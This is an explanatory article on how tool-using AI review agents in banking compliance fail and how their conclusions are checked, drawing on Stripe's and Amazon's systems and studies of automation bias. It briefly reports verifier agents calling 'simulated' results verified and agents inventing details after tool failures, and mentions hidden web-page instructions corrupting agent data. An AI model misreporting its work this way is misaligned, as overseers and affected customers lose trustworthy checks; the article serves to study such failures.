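# Tool-using AI agents in compliance and review work: how they fail and how their conclusions are checked

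## How a review agent uses tools, and how its errors spread

Compliance work means checking whether a person, company, payment or document meets a rule, and keeping proof of the check. Banks do it before they open accounts, and regulators do it when they inspect banks. Every review has a rule, a subject, evidence about the subject, a conclusion, and a record that lets another person trace how the reviewer got from the evidence to the conclusion.

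The standard case is a bank's check on a customer. CFATF's *Recommendation 10* requires the bank to identify the customer and verify the identity from "reliable, independent source documents, data or information". CFATF is the Caribbean counterpart of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that writes the standards against money laundering. The bank must also find the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and understand what the customer wants the account for. It then monitors whether the transactions fit what it has learned. Most of this work is looking things up in registers, lists and files and judging what the entries mean.

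A language model on its own is poorly suited to compliance and review work. Its knowledge stops at its training date, and it can invent a plausible register entry. In *LLM Agents in Law*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list both defects among the reasons developers of legal software have turned to agents, which base their conclusions on databases and statutes that others can consult afterwards. Their survey includes systems for anti-money-laundering work, data protection and due diligence on drug assets.

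A review agent is a language model that calls tools to gather evidence and then states whether something meets a rule. The model only produces text, so when it needs a fact, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a set format for a database query, a web request or a calculation. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the request and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it continues. This result is called an observation. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and observations in one run.

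### One customer check, call by call

Halden Marine Supplies Ltd, an invented company, applies for a payment account in the United States. The rule requires that Halden be listed in the company register under the number it gave and that US sanctions not block it.

The model reads the application, finds that the form does not name the owners, and requests a register lookup with Halden's number. The lookup shows that Halden is active, and that Petra Oram holds 45% of the shares and a company named Corran Holdings holds 55%. To identify Corran's owner, the model requests a second lookup, which shows that Tomas Reeve owns all of it. The model then requests a sanctions-list search for both companies and both people. The only result is a near match for Tomas Reeve, with a score of 88. The model compares the listed man's year of birth with the one in the register, finds a gap of twenty years, and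 concludes that Halden meets the rule. It files a note with the names it searched and its reason for dismissing the match.

The lookup on Corran mattered because of OFAC's 50 Percent Rule. OFAC, the US Treasury office that runs the sanctions lists, treats an entity as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. If Reeve were on the list, Halden would be blocked too, even though Halden itself is not listed.

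OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that only the name field tolerates misspellings and similar-sounding names; the other fields compare characters. The user sets a threshold for how close a match must be. OFAC declines to recommend one and says a search is no substitute for due diligence. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the score measures how alike two names are in sound and spelling, so an 88 doesn't show whether the two Reeves are the same man. The model had to use the birth dates to determine that.

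### Who chooses the next call

Nobody could have planned a search for Corran at the start, because only the first register entry revealed that it existed. Designs differ in how they handle searches that can't be planned in advance, and in what they leave for a reviewer to check.

In a fixed sequence, a programmer chooses every call in advance. Code looks up the company and sends the shareholders' names to the sanctions search, and the model fills one step, such as judging a near match. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls such designs workflows and reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Programs can test the output between any two steps. A reviewer knows in advance which calls the run will make and can concentrate on the model's one judgement. However, a fixed sequence can fail on cases the programmer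 did not foresee. If the code stops at the first layer of shareholders, every customer owned through a holding company passes without a check on its real owner, and all those runs look complete.

In a plan-first design, the model writes the whole list of steps before any of them runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner that produces the list, or a graph of sub-tasks where some depend on others, and an executor that works through it. A person or a program can inspect the plan and catch mistakes before any step runs. *Osprey* (2025) describes a system of this kind for a particle accelerator, whose operators approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything affects the machine. The design also improves security because the agent settles its steps before it reads any outside text. An instruction hidden in a web page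 therefore cannot add a tool call, although it can still corrupt the data that passes from one step to the next.

The price is rigidity, as Del Rosario and her or his co-authors acknowledge.

The model cannot name Corran in a plan for Halden that it writes before the first lookup. Either the plan includes a general step (look up each corporate owner in turn until only people remain), or the model has to plan again after the first observation, which lets outside data shape the plan after all. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that its steps will return accurate information.

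In the ReAct loop, the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the observation before choosing its next call, and it repeats this until it gives an answer. The Halden check ran this way. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop. It defines the context at step t as all observations o and actions a so far, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), and treats the model as a policy π(a_t | c_t) that picks the next action from that context. The paper's innovation was to count language among the actions. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation; its only effect is to add to the context. If the thought is mistaken, every later action has the mistake among its inputs.

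Yao and colleagues gave a 2022 model a small Wikipedia tool and tested the loop on FEVER, a task close to review work in which the model must mark claims as supported, refuted or undecidable. The loop scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for written reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several passages, the loop scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%, but it failed for different reasons. The researchers read 50 failed HotpotQA runs of each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. Of the loop's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including runs that kept repeating the same step, and 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

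It is debatable how much the interleaving itself helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on planning tasks to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task. That weakens the case that ReAct improves a model's reasoning, but a system still needs some loop of this kind to follow an ownership chain of unknown length.

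The loop is the hardest design for a reviewer to check. Two runs on the same customer may contain different calls, so only the trace shows which checks took place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends planning the large steps and using a ReAct loop within each. The written thoughts are weaker evidence than the calls because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop does not establish that the written reasoning explains the action that followed.

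### Where an error can enter

The Halden run went well. It could have gone wrong at seven points.

| Point of entry | In the Halden check | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent takes the shareholders from Halden's own website | A rule in code that ownership must come from a register call |
| Wrong argument | It sets the match threshold to 100, and a listed "Thomas Reeve" does not appear | Code that compares each argument with the file and the firm's settings |
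| Faulty tool result | The register returns an old entry, from before Corran bought its shares | A lookup in a second source |
| Misread result | The model takes the score of 88 for an 88% chance that Reeve is the listed man | A fresh reading of the raw observation |
| Skipped check | It never looks up who owns Corran | A list of required calls, which code compares with the trace |
| Unsupported conclusion | It states that the birth dates differ, though no observation contained them | A rule that each claim must point to an observation |
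| Record that does not match what was done | The note lists four searches and the trace contains three | Code that compares the note with the trace |

Faulty results are hard for an agent to notice during a run. When an agent accepts one as valid on first contact and builds on it, the error is called silent ingestion. Even a sound tool can return different results after an update. OFAC added a new matching algorithm to its search in late 2020. It warns that results may differ from those of the earlier version and advises users to repeat their tests. If a record omits the date and settings of a search, the search may be impossible to reproduce.

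The agent never looks up Corran's owner, so it searches three names instead of four. The search works correctly and finds nothing. The model reads that result correctly, concludes that there is no match, and writes an accurate note about the three searches. Every step after the skipped lookup handled its input correctly, so a reader who starts from the note finds nothing wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced how errors spread in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections of runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. The original error was a wrong decision despite adequate information in 42% of cases, a fabrication in 26%, and a misread or dropped observation in 11%. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven.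 One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong belief. The agents typically changed their next action and kept the assumption behind it.

The tasks were research questions and programming, not compliance work. A language model annotated the runs, and no humans checked whether they agreed with its annotations. The collections also contain only failures, so they exclude runs in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered. The figures therefore describe how uncorrected errors spread but don't measure how often agents correct themselves.

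An agent can also make errors on the way to a right answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports process errors in 36.9% of the successful runs it examined. Relative to how often each stage occurs, errors were less common in retrieval and more common when the agent decided on its answer and wrote it up. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that failures start early, because this paper counts errors at every stage, while Wang and colleagues counted only the earliest fault that led to each failure.

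### The arithmetic of ten steps

Suppose a check takes ten steps, each dependent on the one before, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. It will get all ten right in about 60% of runs (0.95^10).

If a checker catches 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten steps are correct is about 90% (0.99^10). But if the checker shares half of the agent's errors and never catches them, 2.5 of the five percentage points of error remain. It catches 80% of the other 2.5, leaving 0.5. The error rate per step is then 3%, and the chance that all ten steps are correct is about 74% (0.97^10), so the checker loses more than half of its benefit.

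In general, with an error rate e per step, a catch rate c on the errors the checker does not share, a shared fraction s and n steps, the chance of a fully correct run is

[1 − e(1 − c(1 − s))]^n.

If a checker shares half of the agent's errors and catches all the others, the chance that all ten steps are correct rises to 78%. If it shares none of the agent's errors but catches only 60% of them, the chance rises to 82%. A mediocre checker with its own sources of information can therefore be more useful than an excellent one that misses many of the same errors as the agent.

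The 95% is an illustration, and the calculation makes assumptions that real systems don't fully meet: that steps err independently, that someone corrects every error the checker catches, and that the checker never overturns a correct answer. If the 80% checker also overturned 2% of the correct steps, the result would fall from 90% to about 75%. The calculation also assumes that any uncaught error makes the conclusion wrong, although some errors don't affect the conclusion and the agent may correct others on its own.

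Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the assumption that steps are independent. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They then inserted wrong sums into the history. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models erred at the next turn, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. The 60% estimate would therefore be too optimistic for a model without such reasoning. The formula is a better first estimate for a reasoning model, though a wrong fact in the context will still mislead it even if it makes no errors of its own.

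### What makes a check independent

The shared fraction s is the hardest quantity for a firm to see. An independent check tests a conclusion without relying on the model, data or tool result that produced it. A check that shares any of these three can repeat the original error.

Changing the model helps less than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

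Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper converts a correlation ρ among n judges into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is about 1.4 for these three. Errors of leading models and small open ones correlated at only 0.07. However, the small models were much less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven judges reached 91.5% by majority vote, below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone. Adding a different type of system may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language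 models acting as judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

None of these experiments measured customer checks, so they don't give a value of s for a bank. They do suggest that s is unlikely to be zero when the checker is another language model, and having a second model critique the first is a common safeguard.

Data and tool results are easier to keep separate between an agent and its checker. A second model that receives the old register entry for Halden will approve the same wrong owners, however different its training, and so will a compliance officer who reads only the agent's note. Wang and colleagues saw several versions of this among 44 runs with a faulty verification. Some verifiers approved a fabricated fact, some repeated a wrong decision from the same inputs, and some confirmed a correct solution to the wrong task.

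Some independent checks don't need a language model. A short program can compare the names in the register entries with the names in the sanctions search, and stop the case when a corporate owner has no lookup of its own. This would catch the skipped check on Corran every time. It would not detect that the register entry is old, because both sets of names it compares come from that entry. Detecting that requires a second source.

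## Stripe's due-diligence reviews: agents research, people decide

At Stripe, a payments company, a human reviewer checks the agents' work and has to answer every question in a review, whatever the agents found. Phillippi and Cui, who work at Stripe, described the system in *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance*, published on the Amazon Web Services (AWS) Machine Learning Blog in June 2026. Their two co-authors work at AWS, which sells Stripe access to language models through Amazon Bedrock, so the performance figures come from a vendor and its customer.

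The agents help with enhanced due diligence, the deeper check that financial-crime rules require for riskier customers. A reviewer may go from a simple Californian company to a layered corporate structure in the United Arab Emirates or Singapore, where different rules on ownership and risk apply. This example is from *AI-Powered Compliance Investigation Agents for Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025), a summary by the software company ZenML of a talk by the same team. Phillippi and Cui say skilled analysts were spending up to 80% of their time collecting documents from separate systems. The agents do part of this work.

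### A review as a graph of small questions

Stripe's team split the review into small questions because Phillippi and Cui expected a single agent handling the whole review to spend too much effort on the wrong things and too little on what the review needed. The team arranged the questions as a directed acyclic graph, in which an arrow from one question to another means that the second needs the first one's answer. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so no question depends on its own answer. Questions that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

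Programmers set the questions each review must cover, so an agent can't drop one. To answer each question, the agent runs a ReAct loop and chooses its own tool calls, which means it can still skip a lookup.

Small questions are also easier to test. Stripe runs agents only on questions where it has measured answer quality, and people judge those answers against the standard for human work before any live reviewer sees them. ZenML's *AI Agent-Powered Compliance Review Automation for Financial Services* (2024), another summary of the talk, adds that language models may help reject poor versions quickly, but people decide whether a version is good enough to use.

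Splitting the work into shorter runs also costs less, because the model rereads the whole history at every turn. If each turn adds one unit of text, a run of ten turns reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, whereas two runs of five turns read 30 in total. Stripe also caches the repeated text, which Phillippi and Cui say cut costs by 60%.

Stripe's tests may not cover every model its agents use. The agents reach their models through an internal service that can switch to a different model when the usual one is overloaded or fails. The substitute may not answer a question as well as the usual model, and Phillippi and Cui don't say whether Stripe tests the substitutes on each question.

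Stripe stores the full log of every agent run, including the tool calls and their results. The reviewer sees the agent's answer as supplementary research and enters her own. In a newer part of the design, the review software can then pass her answer to the agents working on later questions. Stripe began with questions that agents can research before anyone opens the case, and ZenML attributes the reported time saving to these questions alone.

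### How one wrong answer travels through the graph

Phillippi and Cui don't list Stripe's questions, so the following example uses Halden Marine Supplies, the invented applicant from the previous section. Suppose its review contains three questions:

1. Who owns Halden?
2. Is Halden or any of its owners under sanctions?
3. Does the ownership fit the business that Halden describes?

Arrows run from the ownership question to the other two.

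The agent looks Halden up in the company register and receives an old entry, from before Corran Holdings bought its 55% stake, so it answers that Petra Oram owns the whole company. The reviewer has seen a recent board resolution in the file signed on behalf of Corran, so she orders a current register extract, finds Corran and its owner, Tomas Reeve, and enters both. The software passes her answer to the sanctions question, so the error doesn't carry over, and the agent there searches for Halden, Corran, Oram and Reeve.

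Suppose she accepts the agent's answer. The second agent searches for Halden and Oram and correctly reports that neither name has a match. Because she approved the wrong ownership information, later readers have less reason to doubt it than when it was an agent's draft.

A reviewer's care therefore matters most on questions whose answers many other questions depend on. If a firm can add a second lookup or a second reviewer for only a few questions, the ownership question is a better candidate than one whose answer no other question uses.

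### What the 26% and the 96% measure

Phillippi and Cui report that the median handling time of a review fell by 26% and that reviewers rated the agents' help useful more than 96% of the time. They don't report the number of reviews, the period measured or a comparison group. ZenML describes the 26% as a fall in the average, which is a different quantity. A median can fall by a quarter even if the hardest cases take as long as before.

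Reviewers rate the helpfulness of answers inside the review software, and they can mark an answer down for an error only if they notice it. Suppose they rate 1,000 answers and mark 40 as unhelpful, each because of an error, which makes helpfulness 96%. It would be 96% whether those 40 were all the errors the agents made or only half of them, with another 40 wrong answers rated as helpful.

A compliance department would need the miss rate, which is the share of true violations that the review fails to flag. The post contains no such figure, and ZenML notes that the talk gave no false positive or false negative rates. Phillippi and Cui do mention a 95% detection rate for card-testing attacks, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers, but spotting those payments is a different job from investigating a customer. Stripe could estimate the miss rate by asking experienced reviewers to repeat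 a random sample of closed cases without seeing the agents' answers.

The time saving is ambiguous for a similar reason. Reviewers may be faster because the documents are already collected, or because they read them less closely. A study would have to measure both speed and accuracy to distinguish between these explanations.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study on a system that resembles Stripe's. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In the study's Los Angeles debt cases, the reviewer must check that the creditor's papers meet a list of legal requirements. The AI assistant goes through the requirements one at a time, recommending an answer and highlighting the supporting passages in the original filings, and a person decides. Three trained law students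 independently annotated each case, and their majority view served as the ground truth.

The researchers then compared 66 law students working with and without the assistant. With it, the students were 25.9% faster on the average requirement, nearly the same time saving as Stripe's, and 6.0% more accurate. So a time saving of this size doesn't have to come from careless reading. However, the students had more time and resources than court staff, who spend about four minutes on a case.

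Unaided human decisions are also a weak standard. The court had granted judgment in all 188 cases in the collection, but Worledge and colleagues found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely. A fair test of Stripe's agents would therefore compare reviewers with and without the agents, and check both groups against separately established answers.

### What forcing the tool's output back to the model guarantees

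In the ReAct loop, Stripe's framework stops the model at every tool call and lets it continue only once the real output is in its context. Phillippi and Cui write that this prevents the agent from "hallucinating or fabricating tool results".

A language model works by continuing a text, so after writing a database query it could go on to invent a plausible reply. Stripe's framework prevents this, but the model can still make reasoning errors, as models did when Yao and colleagues tested the loop.

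Phillippi and Cui illustrate the loop with an agent that uses a calculator to divide 10 by π. Suppose the model mistypes π as 3.41. The calculator returns 2.93 instead of the correct 3.18, the framework inserts that number unchanged, and the log shows a real tool call with a real result. An agent reviewing a customer could make the same kind of mistake by searching for a misspelled name.

A genuine result can also be incomplete. A database query may return only the first 50 of 400 transactions, and the agent may describe them as the customer's whole history. The model may also misread a complete result. It may include a detail in its final answer that appeared in no observation, because the framework controls what enters the context but not what the model concludes from it. Agents sometimes add such details after a tool fails, as a later section describes.

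The post also presents the observation step as a checkpoint that keeps the agent's reasoning tied to the data. Inserting a result makes it available to the model but doesn't ensure that the model uses it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents seldom acted on evidence that contradicted their errors.

Phillippi and Cui compare the loop to a feedback control system in engineering. A thermostat, for example, compares the measured temperature with a target and acts on the difference. A review agent has no such target, because the correct answer is what it is trying to find. Even with a target, a thermostat that otherwise works as designed will heat the room to the wrong temperature if its sensor is faulty.

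A rule that each claim must point to an observation would catch an invented birth date but not the old register entry. Stripe relies on the reviewer to catch errors like the old entry.

### Reviewers who have already seen the answer

Stripe's reviewer doesn't share the agent's model, but she relies on the same data if she reads only the agent's answer and the observations behind it. Seeing the answer may also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Researchers have measured this bias by giving people suggestions that the researchers knew were wrong.

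Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a task close to document review. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value for the company's greenhouse-gas emissions "according to the AI", and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers wrote these values themselves, without an AI, so that they could control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

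The workers caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the values that broke a rule on what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were on the screen. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones.

These rates make a large difference over a long review. In the ten-step calculation from the previous section, about 60% of runs are fully correct without a reviewer. A reviewer who never overturns a correct answer and catches 77% of the agent's errors raises that share to about 89%, while one who catches 31% raises it to only about 70%.

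Stripe's reviewers know their rules far better than an online worker knows emissions accounting, so 31% is probably too low for them. The ranking of the errors may still apply to them, because anyone comparing two numbers can see a swapped digit, but a reviewer has to work through the rule to notice a misapplied ownership threshold. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so participants may have missed some errors mainly because the task was hard, rather than because they trusted the AI.

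A trial with doctors comes closer to isolating the effect of the suggestion. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the trial, which was designed to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from GPT-4o, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

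Graders who didn't know which advice a physician had received scored diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of the loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

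The comparison group in this trial had good AI advice, so the result shows how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than with good advice. It doesn't show whether they would have done better with no AI.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

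The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, as Stripe's reviewers do, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent.

In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that 12 observations met its strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

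In the trials that found large effects, the advice was unusually bad. Half of the recommendations to one group of doctors were wrong, while a deployed system may err in a few cases per hundred. Fewer errors mean less total harm, but they also give people less reason to stay alert. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research on recruiters that found signs of "falling asleep at the wheel". The more experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but when they had a higher-quality one, they did worse than inexperienced colleagues.

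Stripe's team also sees the opposite risk. According to ZenML, the team expects reviewers to stop trusting an agent that is helpful only 80% of the time and to do the research themselves, in which case the agent saves no time. But checking the data independently would require reviewers to repeat at least some of that research. On the available evidence, a reviewer at Stripe can catch misread results and bad reasoning if she opens the observations, but she is a weak check on missing or outdated evidence unless she consults a source the agent did not use.

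### Three ways to get a more independent judgement

A firm can reduce, but not eliminate, an agent's influence by asking reviewers to answer before they see the agent's conclusion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. The key distinction was whether the figure was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse.

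*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same order with military cadets and members of the public, and reports that they switched to wrong advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples.

Having the reviewer answer first also gives the firm a record of what she thought on her own. The firm can then count how often seeing the agent's answer led her to fix a mistake and how often it led her to make one. But she has to do the research that the agent was supposed to do for her. A firm could limit this extra work by having her answer first on only a random sample of questions, say one in twenty, which would be enough to measure the agent's influence over time.

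Showing the raw evidence first takes less work. The reviewer sees the register entry before the agent's summary, or instead of it. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighted passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. They also cite research in which explanations of an AI's reasoning made people rely more on its wrong answers, while explanations that let people check an answer against evidence could reduce that reliance.

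Highlighting helps reviewers catch misread results and unsupported conclusions, because they can compare each claim with its source. It doesn't help with evidence that the agent never collected, and it may make an old register entry look more authoritative. To address both problems, the screen would also have to show the date of each record and the lookups that the question requires but the agent did not make.

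Some systems add a warning when an answer looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. However, other models may recognise a deliberately inserted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. Leading models share many of their mistakes, so the light could be green in some of the cases where the reviewer most needs a warning.

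Planting known errors, by contrast, measures how well reviewers check. Beck and colleagues propose placing manipulated items throughout a task to see whether people detect them, though they did not test this. In a system like Stripe's, the software would take a small random share of questions, replace the agent's correct answer with a wrong one, and record whether the reviewer accepted the wrong answer. It would then have to restore the correct answer before the error reached the next question in the graph.

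If reviewers accept 20 of 100 planted errors, the estimated miss rate for errors of that kind is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 29%. If the agents are wrong in 5% of their answers, reviewers would accept wrong answers in about 1% of all cases. The firm has to measure the 5% separately, because planted errors don't measure how often the agents are wrong.

The test's value depends on which errors the firm plants. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers missed 18% of spelling errors and 69% of broken rules, so a firm that planted only spelling errors would have underestimated how many broken rules they missed. For due diligence, the useful errors to plant are an outdated owner, a missing layer of ownership or a search under the wrong name. The software must alter the stored observations to match each planted error. Otherwise a reviewer can find the error by noticing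 that the answer contradicts its evidence, which would not happen with a real outdated record. The firm also needs cases with known correct answers, which it can get by having two people review closed cases without the agent.

How managers judge reviewers can affect the results of a planted-error test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training with cases known to be wrong, and adds that overriding the system should not hurt the careers of reviewers who are judged by a throughput metric. Handling time is one such metric. A reviewer who orders a new register extract for Halden will take longer, and so look worse, than a colleague who accepts the agent's answer, unless the firm also counts the errors each one catches.

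## Amazon's sanctions screening: agents that close cases

At Amazon, AI agents close many sanctions cases without human involvement, whereas Stripe's reviewers decide every question. Amazon described the system in November 2025 in *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening of billions of transactions per day*. The performance figures are Amazon's own measurements, and Amazon both built the agents and sells the cloud services they run on.

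Sanctions screening compares the names of customers and other parties to a transaction with government lists of people and organisations that firms may not deal with. Amazon screens about two billion transactions a day for more than 160 businesses, using OFAC's list and the British Treasury's among others. If a firm misses a listed person, it may have to pay a penalty, and Amazon puts US penalties since 2023 at $2 billion. If it flags an innocent customer, that customer's account or order is delayed while someone investigates, which took days in some manual reviews.

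### Why most name matches are false

A sanctions search has to tolerate different spellings, so it also finds people whose names merely resemble a listed one. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) adds that many listed persons have common given names, transliterated surnames and several aliases.

The main reason, however, is that listed persons are rare. Suppose a bank has a million customers, ten of whom are on a list. Its search flags all ten, plus 0.5% of the others by coincidence, or about 5,000 people. The search classifies 99.5% of customers correctly, but only 10 of its 5,010 alerts, or 0.2%, are true matches. This share, before anyone investigates, is the base rate among the alerts.

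True matches are also rare among real alerts. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,846 watchlist alerts at TikTok Pay, a payment service, of which 156 (1.3%) were true matches. GSS, a screening vendor, similarly claims that almost 99% of the cross-border payments flagged for investigation are false alerts (The Paypers, *GSS, Storm Reply launch AI tool for sanctions screening*).

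Accuracy is a poor measure when few alerts are true matches. A program that cleared all of TikTok Pay's alerts would be 98.7% accurate but would let through every person it was supposed to stop.

### From two billion transactions to one decision

Language models are too slow to compare every transaction with every list. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) found that large models took 0.45 seconds on average to compare two names or addresses. At that rate, one model would take more than 28 years to make two billion comparisons one after another. Fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two strings of characters are, made 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds. Amazon therefore screens in three tiers and uses agents only in the last.

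The first tier is a matching engine that combines fuzzy matching with embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers so that related names end up close together. Amazon tunes it to catch as many potential matches as possible, even if that produces many false alerts. The second tier uses conventional machine learning to discard low-quality matches. Each remaining match opens a case, which agents investigate in the third tier.

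Suppose Tomas Reeve, the invented shareholder from the Halden check, opens a seller account, and a man on a sanctions list has a similar name. Five agents work on the case:

1. The entity type agent determines whether the customer is a person or an organisation. It looks in Amazon's internal records first and falls back on clues such as "LLC" in the name.
2. The name matching agent compares the two names, allowing for nicknames, word order and different scripts.
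3. The address matching agent uses a maps tool to standardise the two addresses and compare their locations.
4. The verified customer information agent examines Reeve's identity documents and account verification records.
5. The recommendation agent weighs the four results, labels the match true or false with a level of confidence, and writes a summary of the case.

A sixth agent, the orchestrator, runs the others in a fixed order set by a graph. The entity type agent always runs before the name matching agent, and the recommendation agent can't start until the other four have reported. Amazon says that in early versions, agents skipped the address check when the names seemed dissimilar. The graph now ensures that the address agent runs, though the agent can still misread the address. The name matching agent has more freedom because fixed rules handle transliteration badly.

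Much of the evidence comes through one tool, the data aggregator, which collects identity records, transaction histories and earlier compliance data from Amazon's internal systems. Suppose it returns the identity document of a different Tomas Reeve, twenty years younger than the listed man. The fourth agent correctly reports that the birth dates differ. The recommendation agent correctly treats this as strong evidence, labels the match false with high confidence and closes the case. A program that compared the account number on the identity record with the one in the case would catch the error. An agent might also treat a mistaken clearance in the earlier compliance data as evidence for a new one.

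The agents also can't recover a match that an earlier tier missed. Huyut built test customers from people on the British and EU lists and gave some of them the spellings a Turkish bank would record. Fuzzy matching found every listed person whose name was unchanged, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Embeddings raised this to 74%. Across all name types, fuzzy matching alone found 93.1%, so even a perfect investigator working from those alerts would have missed 6.9% of the listed people. Filtering can undo some of the gain from embeddings. A rule in Huyut's experiment discarded alerts with low fuzzy scores, including Turkish spellings that only the embeddings had found.

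### When a case reaches a person

A case goes to a human investigator when an agent's confidence score falls below a threshold. Amazon says people are needed only in "rare cases", when the evidence is insufficient or the circumstances fall outside the standard procedures. It also says the agents automate decisions for "over 60% of our volume". AWS News Feed's *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening* (2025) makes both claims, as "automating 60% of cases" and "human review only for edge cases". But if agents decide a little over 60% of cases, people may decide nearly 40%, which is too many to call rare.

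"Rare cases" describes how the third tier is supposed to work once agents have a case, while the 60% is the share of work the system decides automatically. Both could be true if Amazon still sends some kinds of case directly to people. But Amazon doesn't define "volume" or say what happens to the rest, so the share of agent investigations that end with a person is unknown.

A confidence threshold also catches only the errors an agent makes with low confidence. The TikTok Pay agent tested by He and colleagues re-examines its preliminary judgement, rates its confidence as high, moderate or low, and asks a human expert unless the rating is high. When limited to 50 questions, it missed 31 of the 156 true matches. With no limit, it asked 3,121 questions and still missed nine (5.7%), presumably because it was confident in most of those wrong answers. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer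 models may do better.

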